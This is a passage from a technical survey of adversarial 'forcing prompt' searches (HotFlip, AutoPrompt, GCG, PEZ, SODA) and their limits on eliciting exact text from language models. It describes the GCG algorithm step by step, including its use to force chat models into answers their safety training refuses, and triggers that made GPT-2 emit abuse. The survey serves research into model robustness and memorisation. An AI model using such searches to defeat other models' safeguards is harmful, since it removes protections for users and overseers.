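# Forcing a language model's next token, and whether one prompt can elicit every token of a text

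## One prompt per token and one prompt per text: two different questions

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, called a token. A chatbot produces its answers by running such a network repeatedly, adding one token each time. Anyone who can choose part of the input therefore has some control over the output. People mostly exercise that control by writing instructions, but a program can also search for an input that produces a chosen token. It makes small changes to the input and keeps those that raise the token's probability. The search often ends with a short, usually meaningless string after which the chosen token is the model's most probable continuation. An input of this kind is a forcing prompt.

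Researchers have searched for forcing prompts since 2019, partly to measure what models have memorised and partly to test how well safety training holds up. They have found that short prompts can force nearly any next word in ordinary text. This does not imply that a single prompt can make the model produce any chosen text from beginning to end, because each word may need a different prompt. Writing the two claims in symbols makes the difference easier to see.

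### Tokens, prompts and greedy decoding

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of V tokens, where V ranges from about 30,000 in Meta's first Llama model to 128,256 in Llama 3. For example, if the vocabulary contains each word of "The kettle boiled over at noon." as a single token, the sentence is a text y of n = 7 tokens, from y₁ = "The" to y₇, the full stop.

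For an input s, the model computes the next-token distribution p(v | s), which gives a probability for each token v in the vocabulary. The probability that the whole sentence follows s is the product of seven such probabilities: the probability of "The" after s, of "kettle" after s and "The", and so on to the full stop. Greedy decoding generates text by taking the most probable token after s, written top(s), appending it to the input and repeating. It involves no chance, so the same input always gives the same output. The usual alternative, sampling, draws each token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

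A token can be the most probable one and still have a low probability. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) makes this point about greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If each of the seven tokens ranked first with a probability of 4%, sampling would produce the sentence about once in six billion tries, while greedy decoding would produce it every time. From here on, forcing a token means making it rank first, whatever its probability.

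Usually only part of the input is open to choice. The rest, such as a company's standing instructions, a document under discussion or the text written so far, is fixed. The fixed part is called the imposed context, x, and the part open to choice is the prompt, u. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023) take this division from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system towards a desired state. They put u in front of x and ask whether some u makes a given token the model's most likely next token. The reachable set of an imposed context is the set of all outputs that some allowed prompt can elicit in that context.

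Prompts can be hard or soft. A hard prompt consists of tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so each position can hold only one of V vectors. A soft prompt skips the lookup and puts learned vectors straight into the input, whether or not they match any token. Every hard prompt is therefore also a soft prompt, so soft prompts can do at least as much. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on small networks that predict coin flips. A learned soft prefix of length six beat all 64 hard prefixes of that length, so a poor search for hard prefixes cannot explain the gap. According to *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), learned vectors in the input are more expressive than tokens, and learned vectors in every layer of the network are more expressive still.

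### The two questions in symbols

To test whether a prompt forces "over", the fourth token of the sentence, we must first specify which tokens precede it. Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens, "The kettle boiled", regardless of what the model would have produced. The name comes from the training of recurrent networks. *ACtuAL* (2017) describes this training as evaluating the model at each step on the next true token, given the true tokens before it. In free-running generation, the model continues from its own previous output, right or wrong. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) makes the same distinction between known previous values and predicted ones.

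With teacher forcing in place, the per-token question is whether

for every position i from 1 to n there is a prompt uᵢ such that top(uᵢ x y₁…yᵢ₋₁) = yᵢ.

The whole-text question is whether

there is a prompt u such that, for every position i from 1 to n, top(u x y₁…yᵢ₋₁) = yᵢ.

The two questions differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". A prompt that elicits the whole text also answers the per-token question, since it can be used at every position. But having a prompt for each token doesn't guarantee a single prompt for the whole text, just as every door in a building can have a key without one key opening them all. A toy model shows how large this gap can be.

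A model can be easy to force one token at a time and still be unable to produce most texts from any single prompt. Suppose a model's top choice is always the first token of its input. Putting "kettle" in front of any context makes "kettle" the next token, so a one-token prompt can force any token at any position. But if the model keeps generating from a prompt that begins with "kettle", it repeats "kettle" without end. The only texts that one prompt can elicit in full are therefore those that repeat a single token. There are V of these at each length, where V is the vocabulary size, and longer prompts do not add any. No prompt elicits "The kettle boiled over at noon.", though each of its tokens is easy to force. Nobody would build this model, but it is a valid next-token predictor, so any argument from per-token success to whole-text success must also rely on how the particular model responds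 to prompts.

The toy model also shows that the information in per-token forcing comes from whoever changes the prompt between tokens, since that person must already have the text. The seven prompts together can easily be as long as the sentence, in which case the procedure is close to dictation. A whole-text prompt stays fixed, so the same string has to make "kettle" the top choice at position two, a different token the top choice at position three, and so on through the text. Bhargava and colleagues report that prompts of ten tokens or fewer force the correct last token in over 97% of the Wikipedia passages they tried. That finding concerns the per-token question, because each prompt has to force only one token, after genuine text.

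### Why teacher forcing is enough, and how one error undoes it

The whole-text question as written tests each position with the correct earlier tokens supplied (teacher forcing), but we want the model to produce the text unaided. The two conditions are equivalent, as a short induction shows. Suppose that top(u x y₁…yᵢ₋₁) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n, with no ties. When the model generates unaided by greedy decoding, the first input is u x, so the first token is y₁. If the first i − 1 generated tokens are y₁…yᵢ₋₁, then the input at step i is u x y₁…yᵢ₋₁, the same as under teacher forcing, so the next token is yᵢ. Greedy decoding therefore emits all n tokens in order.

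Conversely, if greedy decoding reproduces the text, each token was the top choice after the true tokens before it. For the model to end its output after the full stop, the prompt must also force the end-of-text symbol as an eighth token. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, include this symbol in their definition of an output.

Because of this equivalence, a search program can check a prompt with one teacher-forced pass through the network instead of the n sequential passes that generation needs. Search programs therefore tend to test only with teacher forcing. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran one published search program on eight target texts with each of two versions of Llama 2 13B. In 11 of the 16 runs, the program reported success because every token was the top choice under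 teacher forcing, but greedy decoding then failed to reproduce the target. This doesn't refute the proof, because the mismatch comes from rounding. Generation works token by token and reuses stored intermediate results, so its rounding differs slightly from that of a single pass. That difference can change the top choice when the right token leads by a very small margin, as it often does when a search halts at its first success. A success reported by such a program is therefore weak evidence until greedy decoding has reproduced the text.

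A real error does much more damage in free running than its share of the teacher-forced score suggests. Say a prompt gets six of the seven tokens right and fails at position three, where "whistled" outranks "boiled". The teacher-forced score is 86%, because the test puts "boiled" back before it moves on. In free running, "whistled" stays in the input. The test never tried that input, so the four correct predictions after the error can't be used to predict what follows, and only the first two tokens, "The kettle", are certain to match the text.

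On longer texts the effect is severe even if errors are rare. If each position of a 100-token text had an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole text would come out right 37% of the time. But errors may not be independent, and they may fall where they do more damage. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) trains a single soft-prompt vector to reproduce a long passage, and counts the passage as reconstructed when teacher-forced accuracy exceeds 99%, which allows up to 15 misses in 1,568 tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) tested such vectors in free running. For three Llama models, vectors that scored about 99% under teacher forcing scored between 0.2% and 0.4% under greedy decoding, because almost all the misses fell on the first two tokens and everything after them went wrong. In another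 comparison, the average score was 99.96% under teacher forcing but 40% under greedy decoding, and the greedy scores had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. A spread that wide means that nearly every passage came out either whole or hardly at all. Where the teacher-forced score was exactly 100%, the greedy score was too, as the induction requires.

### Counting prompts and counting texts

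Hard prompts of a given length can elicit only a limited number of whole texts, and this limit holds for every model, however large or well trained. With the imposed context fixed, greedy decoding turns each prompt into exactly one continuation, so the Vᵏ prompts of k tokens reach at most Vᵏ different texts of n tokens. There are Vⁿ texts of n tokens, so k-token prompts can reach at most a fraction Vᵏ⁻ⁿ of them.

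The number of prompts shorter than n tokens is 1 + V + V² + … + Vⁿ⁻¹ = (Vⁿ − 1)/(V − 1), which is less than 1/(V − 1) of the number of n-token texts. With V = 50,000 and n = 100, there are about 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹ texts, and at most one in 49,999 of them has a whole-text hard prompt shorter than itself. If the prompt is limited to 50 tokens, that maximum share falls to about one in 10²³⁵. Sampling instead of greedy decoding doesn't avoid this limit, because a prompt can give a probability above one half to at most one text of a given length.

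Nearly all of those texts are gibberish. Ordinary prose is far more predictable, which changes the count. A token to which the model gives probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a token with one chance in eight carries 3 bits. Suppose the model predicts some kind of text at an average of 3 bits a token. A typical 100-token passage then carries 300 bits, and there are roughly 2³⁰⁰ passages like it. One prompt token is a choice among 50,000, so it carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. Telling 2³⁰⁰ passages apart therefore takes 300/15.6 ≈ 19.2 prompt tokens, or at least about 20. At the same rate, the sentence about the kettle carries 21 bits and needs at least two prompt tokens.

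These figures are estimates for typical text. Some texts will have shorter prompts, and a passage that the model has memorised may have a much shorter one. There is also no guarantee that a 20-token prompt exists for any given passage, because that would require the prompts to be spread evenly over all the plausible passages, with hardly any two leading to the same one. The rate of 3 bits per token is realistic for books. Kuratov and colleagues found that their vectors removed an average of 4,866 bits of uncertainty from passages of 1,568 tokens, and Tarasov and colleagues found 4,391 bits over an average of 1,438 tokens, which are both about 3.1 bits per token. Those figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, whose larger vocabulary makes each prompt token worth 17 bits, so the estimated prompt length for a 100-token text drops from 20 tokens to 18.

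Soft prompts face a limit of the same form, but a much higher one. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that one vector can encode at most d·b/log₂ V tokens, where d is the number of entries in the vector, b is the number of bits per entry and V is the vocabulary size. A vector of 2,048 entries at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, enough for 1,931 arbitrary tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary. A hard token in the same position holds 17 bits. Later experiments show that one learned vector can reproduce a whole text, which does not conflict with the count for hard prompts.

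The counting argument limits how many texts have short prompts, but it doesn't identify which ones do. There is probably no quick general way to tell. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some hard prompt within a length limit makes greedy decoding produce a given answer, even with only one query and one answer. One can check a proposed prompt quickly, but a fast method that always determined whether one exists would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The proof encodes logic puzzles in transformers built for the purpose. It is a worst-case result, so a search on a particular trained model may still work well.

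### Quoting the text and asking for it back

So far, the whole-text question has an easy answer that requires no search. If a prompt says "Repeat the following text exactly" and then gives the text, a competent chatbot will often copy it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, using the first 50 tokens of 6,000 Wikipedia entries. Half of the entries were in the training data and half were newer than the model. With greedy decoding, the model copied 70.1% of the entries in its training data and 70.6% of the newer ones exactly, to the character. About 30% of the copies contained errors even though the text was in the prompt, but a differently worded request might have fixed some of them.

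A prompt somewhat longer than the text can elicit the whole text so often that finding one is unremarkable. The question becomes interesting if the prompt must be shorter than the text, so that the model has to supply what the prompt leaves out. It is also interesting if an imposed context interferes with copying, such as standing instructions to refuse or a long document between the request and the start of the answer. In that case, it is uncertain whether any prompt works, however long.

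Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, include the length condition in their definition of memorisation. For a text y, they take the shortest prompt from which greedy decoding produces exactly y, and divide the length of y by the length of that prompt. A four-token prompt for the seven-token sentence about the kettle would score 1.75. A text from the training data counts as memorised if it scores above 1. They reject the looser test of whether some prompt elicits the text, because a model that is good at repeating its prompt would then count as having memorised everything.

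To check the measure, they searched for short prompts for texts that should have none. They used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which improves a hard prompt by swapping one token at a time. On Pythia, a family of open models, they found no prompt shorter than its target for any of 100 random strings, or for any sentence they took from news articles newer than the models. The result for random strings was almost certain in advance. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that even one of 100 random strings has a shorter prompt is at most 0.2%, regardless of the model or search method. The news sentences are better evidence, because counting does not rule out short prompts for predictable text. But GCG's failure to find a shorter prompt does not prove that none exists.

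Two years later, Cooper and colleagues did find a case. A 22-token prompt elicits from Llama 2 13B a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA finals, long after the model was trained. The prompt is only one token shorter than the remark, and the test was looser. It required the tokens' average probability (the geometric mean) to be at least 0.9, rather than requiring every token to be the top choice. Over 23 tokens, that guarantees the full remark a probability of only about 9%. The prompt also contains several words of the remark, so the model is partly copying. The case shows that a ratio above 1 does not prove memorisation, but it is weak evidence that unseen prose generally has short whole-text prompts.

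Some long texts also have very short prompts because a simple procedure generates them. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention "count from 1 to 1000", to which a chat model can respond with thousands of tokens, and set such cases aside as algorithmic. The counting argument allows for these texts because they are few and because, once the sequence has begun, each further token carries almost no information.

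### Four meanings of "universal"

Papers use the word "universal" for at least four properties of prompts, which differ in what the prompt is universal over. In the table, G(s) is the text that greedy decoding emits from the input s.

| Universal across | Claim about one fixed prompt u |
|---|---|
| positions of one text | for every i, top(u x y₁…yᵢ₋₁) = yᵢ |
| contexts | for every x in some set, G(u x) has the desired effect |
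| targets | for every y in some set, G(u x) = y once the context x names y |
| models | for every model in some set, G(u x) = y |

A whole-text prompt is universal across the positions of its text, but it need not be universal in any other way. If one more sentence of imposed context follows the prompt, it is no longer guaranteed to elicit the text, because the induction covered only the inputs tested.

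A universal trigger usually means a fixed string intended to work across contexts, whether placed before or after the input. Its effect may be as small as one forced token. Yu and colleagues study a more demanding version, in which a single prompt has to serve a whole list of queries, each with its own correct answer. They prove that, for some lists of queries, hard prompts of polynomial length cannot make any transformer with fixed weights produce every possible list of answers to within a set error. This is unsurprising because their length limit depends on the longest answer and not on the number of queries, so with enough queries there are more possible lists of answers than prompts. They also prove that when the prompt is much longer than the task, the model will, with high probability, give the same answer, taken from the prompt, to all queries that have the same length and the same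 last token. Someone who wants a trigger to override its context would want this result, though it is a failure for someone who wants a question answered.

A fixed prompt in a fixed context cannot be universal across targets, because each input has only one greedy output. A prompt can be universal in this sense only if the target appears elsewhere in the input and the prompt makes the model repeat it. People sometimes say "universal" when they mean that a search can find a different prompt for each target. That is a claim about the search, or about the model's reachable set, rather than about any single prompt.

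Differences in vocabulary complicate universality across models. A string that is ten tokens long for one model may be fourteen for another, with the breaks between tokens in different places. A prompt shared across models is therefore a string of characters, which each model's tokenizer converts into that model's own hard prompt.

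## 2019 to 2023: searching for a forcing prompt by swapping tokens

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ hard prompts of ten tokens, so a search for a forcing prompt can't try them all. The methods researchers developed between 2019 and 2023 test only a tiny share. A program starts from an arbitrary prompt, estimates which single-token swaps would make the target more likely, tests the most promising ones on the model, and keeps the best. It then repeats this from the new prompt, often several hundred times. The estimate requires the model's weights, so these searches run on models that anyone can download.

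### Why ordinary gradient descent fails on tokens

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. They choose a loss, a number that falls as the output improves, and calculate its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. They then adjust every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeat. A search for a forcing prompt can use the same mathematics, but it changes the prompt and keeps the weights fixed. For a single target token, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the target. The loss is 0 when p = 1 and 1.5 when p is about 22%.

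Swapping tokens is difficult to optimize because a token cannot change by a small amount. Token index numbers are in arbitrary order, so token 4,001 need not resemble token 4,000. The vectors that the model looks up for tokens do vary continuously, and the loss has a gradient with respect to them. But a small step away from one token's vector almost always ends at a point that matches no token. A soft prompt can use that point, but a hard prompt requires rounding it to the nearest token, which is usually the original one. A large step can reach other tokens, but the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point.

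The gradient can still give a score for every token, as *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on prompts that activate chosen features inside a model, explains. Looking up row i of a table is not differentiable, but it gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. That multiplication is differentiable. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so a single calculation scores all possible replacements.

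### The swap estimate, with a worked example

Suppose one position of the prompt holds token v, whose vector is e_v, and let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to that vector. Close to e_v the loss is nearly linear, so moving the vector by a small amount δ changes the loss by about δ · g, the sum of the products of their entries. Replacing v with w moves the vector by e_w − e_v. The estimated change in loss is therefore

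L(with w) − L(with v) ≈ (e_w − e_v) · g.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate to find small character changes that make a classifier mislabel a news story. One forward pass and one backward pass give g for every position, and scoring each candidate swap then takes only a short multiplication. Without the estimate, each candidate would need its own forward pass, or about 500,000 passes to compare all the single swaps in a ten-token prompt.

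The term e_v · g is the same for every replacement at a given position, so a program can leave it out when ranking replacements at that position. The program needs the full difference to compare swaps at different positions.

A toy model with two-number vectors shows how the estimate works and how it goes wrong. The prompt is one token placed before "The", and the target is "kettle". The loss depends on the prompt token's vector (a, b) as L = (a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)². The current prompt is "lamp", with the vector (0, 0), so the loss is 1.5 and the gradient is (−2, −1). For the replacement "tea", with the vector (0.8, 0.4), the estimated change in loss is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.4 × (−1) = −2.0.

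| Replacement | Vector | Estimated change | True change | True new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | (2, 1) | −5.0 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| tea | (0.8, 0.4) | −2.0 | −1.28 | 0.22 |
| spoon | (0.5, 0.6) | −1.6 | −1.17 | 0.33 |
| moon | (−0.4, 0.2) | +0.6 | +0.78 | 2.28 |

The estimate puts "stove" first and predicts a loss of −3.5, which is impossible because this loss cannot fall below zero. The vector for "stove" lies in a good direction but much too far away for the straight-line approximation to hold. A program that used the estimate alone would choose "stove" and raise the probability of "kettle" from 22% to 37%. If it ran the model on the two tokens with the best estimates, it would choose "tea" and raise the probability to 80%. Later searches also use the estimate to shortlist tokens, then test them by running the model.

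### Universal triggers and AutoPrompt

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the estimate to search for short strings that push a model towards a chosen prediction whatever text they accompany. They wanted to expose weaknesses and learn which patterns the models relied on. Their program began with a trigger such as "the the the", attached it to a batch of examples and averaged the gradient over the batch. It then moved through the trigger from left to right. At each position it tried the replacements with the best estimates (20 of them, for example) and kept the few versions with the lowest true loss.

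Triggers of one to three words were enough to change a classifier's output. One model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and adding a single word made it label 99.43% of true entailments as contradictions. Adding three words to positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. These classifiers have only two or three possible outputs, so forcing a particular output is much easier than forcing a particular token out of 50,000.

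Their experiment on question answering is closer to forcing a text. The models answer by selecting a phrase from a paragraph, so Wallace and colleagues put the answer they wanted inside the trigger and searched for tokens to surround it. One model then returned exactly that phrase for 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. When they replaced the phrase but kept the surrounding tokens, the rates were 41% to 49%. The surrounding tokens evidently made the model copy whatever stood between them, so the same tokens worked for several targets as long as the input contained the target.

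Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that made GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produce text resembling thirty abusive samples, and 63 of 100 outputs contained explicit abuse of that kind. They did not try to force an exact text. They argued that a strong model continues the user's text grammatically, so no trigger can produce one specific output after every input. This is a reasonable expectation about trained models, not a proof.

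A year later, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to find out what models had already learned. It studied BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a blank in a sentence. Such a model may fail to produce a fact it has learned if the sentence is badly worded, so AutoPrompt searches for the wording automatically. It places a few trigger tokens between the subject and the blank, and uses the same tokens for every fact of one type, such as the instruments that musicians play. At each step it takes one trigger position, lists the k replacements with the best estimates (k was 10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments), runs the model on each and keeps the best.

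On a standard set of facts, BERT's first choice for the blank was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt's wording, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt. Shin and colleagues barred the search from using proper nouns, or any token that was an answer in the training data, so that the prompts could not contain common answers. The gain is good evidence that BERT could produce more correct answers than earlier prompts had shown. But each prompt was used for a whole group of facts and filled one blank at a time, which is very different from making a model write a particular sentence.

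### GCG, step by step

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) became the standard search for forcing prompts after Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used it to test the safety training of chat models. Their usual target was the opening of an answer that a model would otherwise refuse to give, but the algorithm accepts any target. If s is the whole input, including the prompt, the loss for a target text y₁…yₙ is

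L = −[ln p(y₁ | s) + ln p(y₂ | s y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | s y₁…yₙ₋₁)].

One teacher-forced pass gives the whole sum. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start from any prompt of the chosen length, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient at every prompt position.
3. For each position, use the swap estimate to list the k most promising replacements.
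4. Make B copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick a position at random and insert a random token from that position's list.
5. Compute the true loss of every copy, and make the copy with the lowest loss the new prompt.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after T rounds.

Zou and colleagues used prompts of 20 tokens with k = 256, B = 512 and T = 500. Each round takes one backward pass and a little over 500 forward passes, and a full run tests 256,000 prompts. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token prompts, and about 640,000 of them differ from any given prompt in one token. A full run therefore tests fewer prompts than one exhaustive round of single-token swaps would.

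If the loss falls below ln 2, or about 0.69, the whole target has a probability above one half. Every token in it must then have a probability above one half, so every token ranks first and greedy decoding emits the target, apart from the rounding problem in stored results. Forcing can also succeed at a much higher loss, as in the earlier example of seven tokens that all rank first at 4% each, where the loss is 22.5. A search that stops only when the loss is low may therefore continue long after it has found a prompt that forces the target.

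Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, use a loss that fits greedy decoding better. The loss at each position is the highest probability of any token minus the target token's probability, and these differences are summed over the text. The sum is zero exactly when each target token ranks first or ties for first.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in step 4. AutoPrompt tests replacements at one position chosen in advance, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 exact target strings, using the same settings for both. On Vicuna 7B, a chat model derived from Llama, GCG forced 88 of the strings and AutoPrompt forced 25. On Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG forced 57 and AutoPrompt forced 3. A likely reason is that the position AutoPrompt chooses often has no good swap left, which wastes the round. The prompts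 were usually longer than the targets, which averaged 16 tokens in the full collection, so these results don't show that a short prompt can elicit a longer text.

It is less clear how much the gradient contributes. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) found that GCG did not significantly outperform a greedy search without gradients when both had the same number of steps, number of candidates and starting prompt. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a learned prediction of the gradient, and notes that the prediction need not be exact because the search still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep. Both papers fit the toy example, in which a poor estimate did no harm once the program had tested "tea" as well as "stove". The search may therefore work mostly because of its 512 exact tests per round.

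GCG only swaps tokens, so the prompt keeps its starting length even if a shorter one would do. Step 5 takes the best copy in the batch without comparing it with the current prompt, so the loss can rise from one round to the next and the search can return to an earlier prompt. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), which used GCG to search for texts that a scoring model rates very high or very low, reports that the original algorithm is prone to such loops on sequences of two to five tokens. Changes from a later variant called Faster-GCG helped most at those lengths.

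### Rounding vectors and building prompts backwards

PEZ, introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), stays closer to ordinary gradient descent. It keeps a soft prompt in memory and rounds it to the nearest tokens to produce a hard one. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes each step as computing the gradient at the rounded prompt but applying the resulting change to the soft prompt. The soft prompt can therefore move between tokens. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) presents PEZ as a combination of soft-prompt training and discrete search, since it works on vectors but returns tokens.

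In the toy model above, suppose the program moves against the gradient with a step size of 0.1. The first step goes from "lamp" at (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.1), where the nearest token is still "lamp". A program that went back to the rounded token after every step would never leave "lamp". PEZ keeps the point (0.2, 0.1), takes the gradient at "lamp" again and moves to (0.4, 0.2), where "spoon" is nearest. The gradient at "spoon" then moves the soft prompt to (0.5, 0.24), where "tea" is nearest. PEZ has found the best token in three steps without comparing any alternatives.

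PEZ has done much worse at forcing exact text on real models. Zou and colleagues report that it forced none of the 100 strings on either model. The nearest token to a good vector can be a bad token, and PEZ does not test others nearby. It also tried far fewer prompts per target, at most 8,000 (16 in parallel over 500 steps) to GCG's 256,000. Even if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, PEZ used only about a tenth as much as GCG. PEZ was far behind GCG at those settings, but the comparison doesn't show how large the gap would be with equal computation.

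For very short prompts, there is a simpler method that needs no gradient, which Bhargava and colleagues call greedy back-generation. It tries every token in the vocabulary as a one-token prompt in front of the imposed context and keeps the one that makes the target most likely. It then tries every token in front of that one, keeps the best, and repeats until the prompt is long enough. Each prompt token requires one forward pass for each token in the vocabulary, so a three-token prompt with a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 96,000 passes.

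Back-generation never revises a token, so it misses pairs of tokens that work only in combination, unless the second token already looks good on its own. Bhargava and colleagues found that it did better than GCG for prompts of up to three tokens and worse for longer ones, so they used each method where it was stronger. GCG tends to loop on very short sequences, which may partly explain why it did worse on the shorter prompts.

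### Improvements on GCG in 2025 and 2026

Researchers claim that many later methods beat GCG, but these claims are hard to compare. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), whose software library *TROPT* brings these searches together, point out that each new variant comes with its own models, settings and additional changes, such as a different loss. A higher success rate may therefore have little to do with the search itself. Much of this work also measures whether a model complies with a request rather than whether it emits a given string, which makes the results less informative about forcing an exact text.

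*Claudini* (2026) made a cleaner comparison. Each target was a string of ten random tokens, the prompt had 15 tokens with no other context, and every method used the same amount of compute. Because the targets were random, no method could benefit from text the model was already likely to write. The researchers tuned the settings of the 25 best existing methods, with 100 trials each, on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model. The best result was a loss of 1.41, from a GCG variant called I-GCG. They also had an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, rewrite the search programs and test its own versions. Its sixth version beat the tuned I-GCG, and its 82nd had about a tenth of I-GCG's loss. The agent made these improvements largely by combining techniques from existing methods.

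A second experiment on the same model gives a rough idea of how far plain GCG lags behind. An agent based on GPT-5.5 started with GCG alone, spent most of its effort tuning GCG's settings, and reduced the loss to 6.03. The agent based on Opus 4.6, which had access to all 33 earlier methods and their results, reached 0.12. The GPT-5.5 run was not a controlled test of GCG, both figures come from the targets used for development, and a loss does not translate directly into a share of targets forced. Still, the gap is large, and it comes from the searches rather than from a limit on what prompts can do. The prompt was longer than the target, so an instruction to repeat the string could have solved the task. According to *Claudini*, only GPT-5.5 found that strategy.

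Skapars and colleagues report another large gain over GCG on a related problem, recovering the exact input that produced an output. Their method, SODA, puts a weighted mixture of all tokens at each input position and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. It also keeps shrinking the numbers that set the weights towards zero, and restarts from time to time to escape dead ends. On a 33-million-parameter model with random inputs of up to ten tokens, SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs when it had the model's scores for every possible next token, compared with 14.1% for PEZ and 11.8% for GCG.

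Given only 25 tokens of output text, SODA recovered 3.6% of the inputs, GCG 1.7% and PEZ 0.9%. This setting is closer to forcing, where only the target text is given. But if a method finds a different prompt that yields the same text, this test counts it as a failure, while a forcing search would count it as a success. SODA's fourfold lead over the next-best method with full scores is therefore not evidence of as large a lead at forcing. PEZ beat GCG with full scores but did worse than GCG with text alone, so a ranking of methods on one task may not hold on another.

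### What a success and a failure prove

If greedy decoding produces the target from a prompt, that proves a forcing prompt exists, regardless of how the program found it or how accurate its estimates were. The proof covers only that model, imposed context and target.

A failed search does not show that no forcing prompt exists. Skapars and colleagues note that when their own method fails, the input may not exist, it may have a different length, or the search may have missed it. Misses can be common. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, AutoPrompt failed on 97 of 100 strings, but GCG found prompts for at least 54 of those 97 with the same prompt length and number of rounds. Shin and colleagues made the same point about knowledge in 2020, when they described prompting as a lower bound on what a model knows.

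A failed search is evidence that no prompt of the length searched exists, but its weight depends on how often the search succeeds on similar cases and on how likely such a prompt seemed beforehand. The method of Skapars and colleagues finds 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps. When a search of that length fails, they conclude with 90% confidence that any input behind the output has some other length. But the 90% is the chance of finding a four-token input if one exists, not the chance that none exists after a failed search. If we were 99% sure beforehand that a four-token input existed, a failed search would only lower this to about 91%. For forcing prompts the success rate is usually unknown, because nobody has a collection of hard targets known to have short prompts.

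Single-token prompts are the one exception, because the first round of back-generation tries the whole vocabulary. If the target never ranks first, no one-token prompt forces it in that context. The program has to check the target's rank after every candidate token, not only after the one that gives the target its highest probability, since a different token might rank the target first with a lower probability. For two-token prompts, the same proof would need V² passes, about a billion for a vocabulary of 32,000, and for three tokens it is infeasible.

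### What the prompts look like

Most prompts found by these searches look like nonsense, but often they are not random. For the relation between an athlete and a playing position, AutoPrompt produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is ungrammatical but clearly about sport. Some prompts for RoBERTa contained more words with no visible connection to the task. Wallace and colleagues found that their triggers for sentence pairs consisted of words strongly associated with the target label in the training data. Common word associations explained only part of their triggers for question answering, such as "because" in triggers for "why" questions.

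They also shuffled the tokens of the question-answering triggers. This usually lowered the success rate a great deal, but the best shuffle nearly matched the original. Deleting any one token always made the trigger less effective on the model it came from but sometimes more effective on a different model, so some tokens helped only because of quirks in the original model. Searches from other starting points gave triggers with similar losses, which suggests that a target usually has many forcing prompts if it has any.

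In *Prompts have evil twins* (2024), Melamed, McCabe and colleagues started from ordinary written prompts and searched for other strings that led the model to similar output. For many prompts they found one that was unintelligible to people, and some of these strings also worked on other models. A twin only has to elicit the same general behaviour as the original prompt, which is a weaker requirement than eliciting one exact text.

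Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2025) analyzed such prompts in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They found that the last token is often intelligible and strongly affects the output. Some of the earlier tokens can be deleted without changing the output, probably because the search fixes the prompt's length in advance and has to fill every position. Of the remaining tokens, some can be replaced with unrelated ones, while others are keywords loosely related to the text that follows. In these experiments the output comes directly after the last prompt token. When an imposed context separates the two, as in the experiments of Bhargava and colleagues, the last prompt token may well have less influence.

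## 2023: which next tokens a short prompt can force

A successful search proves that one target has a forcing prompt in one context, but it shows little about how common such targets are. In 2023, two groups of researchers used control theory to study this broader question. One group reasoned mathematically from assumptions about well-trained models, while the other ran searches on thousands of short passages and counted how often they succeeded.

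### Controllability over meaningful sentences

In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues asked whether a user can steer a chatbot into any state by choosing the right prompts. They considered only "meaningful" sentences, which they defined as those that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. The pieces must be longer than single tokens, since otherwise every string would count, but the definition doesn't specify their exact size.

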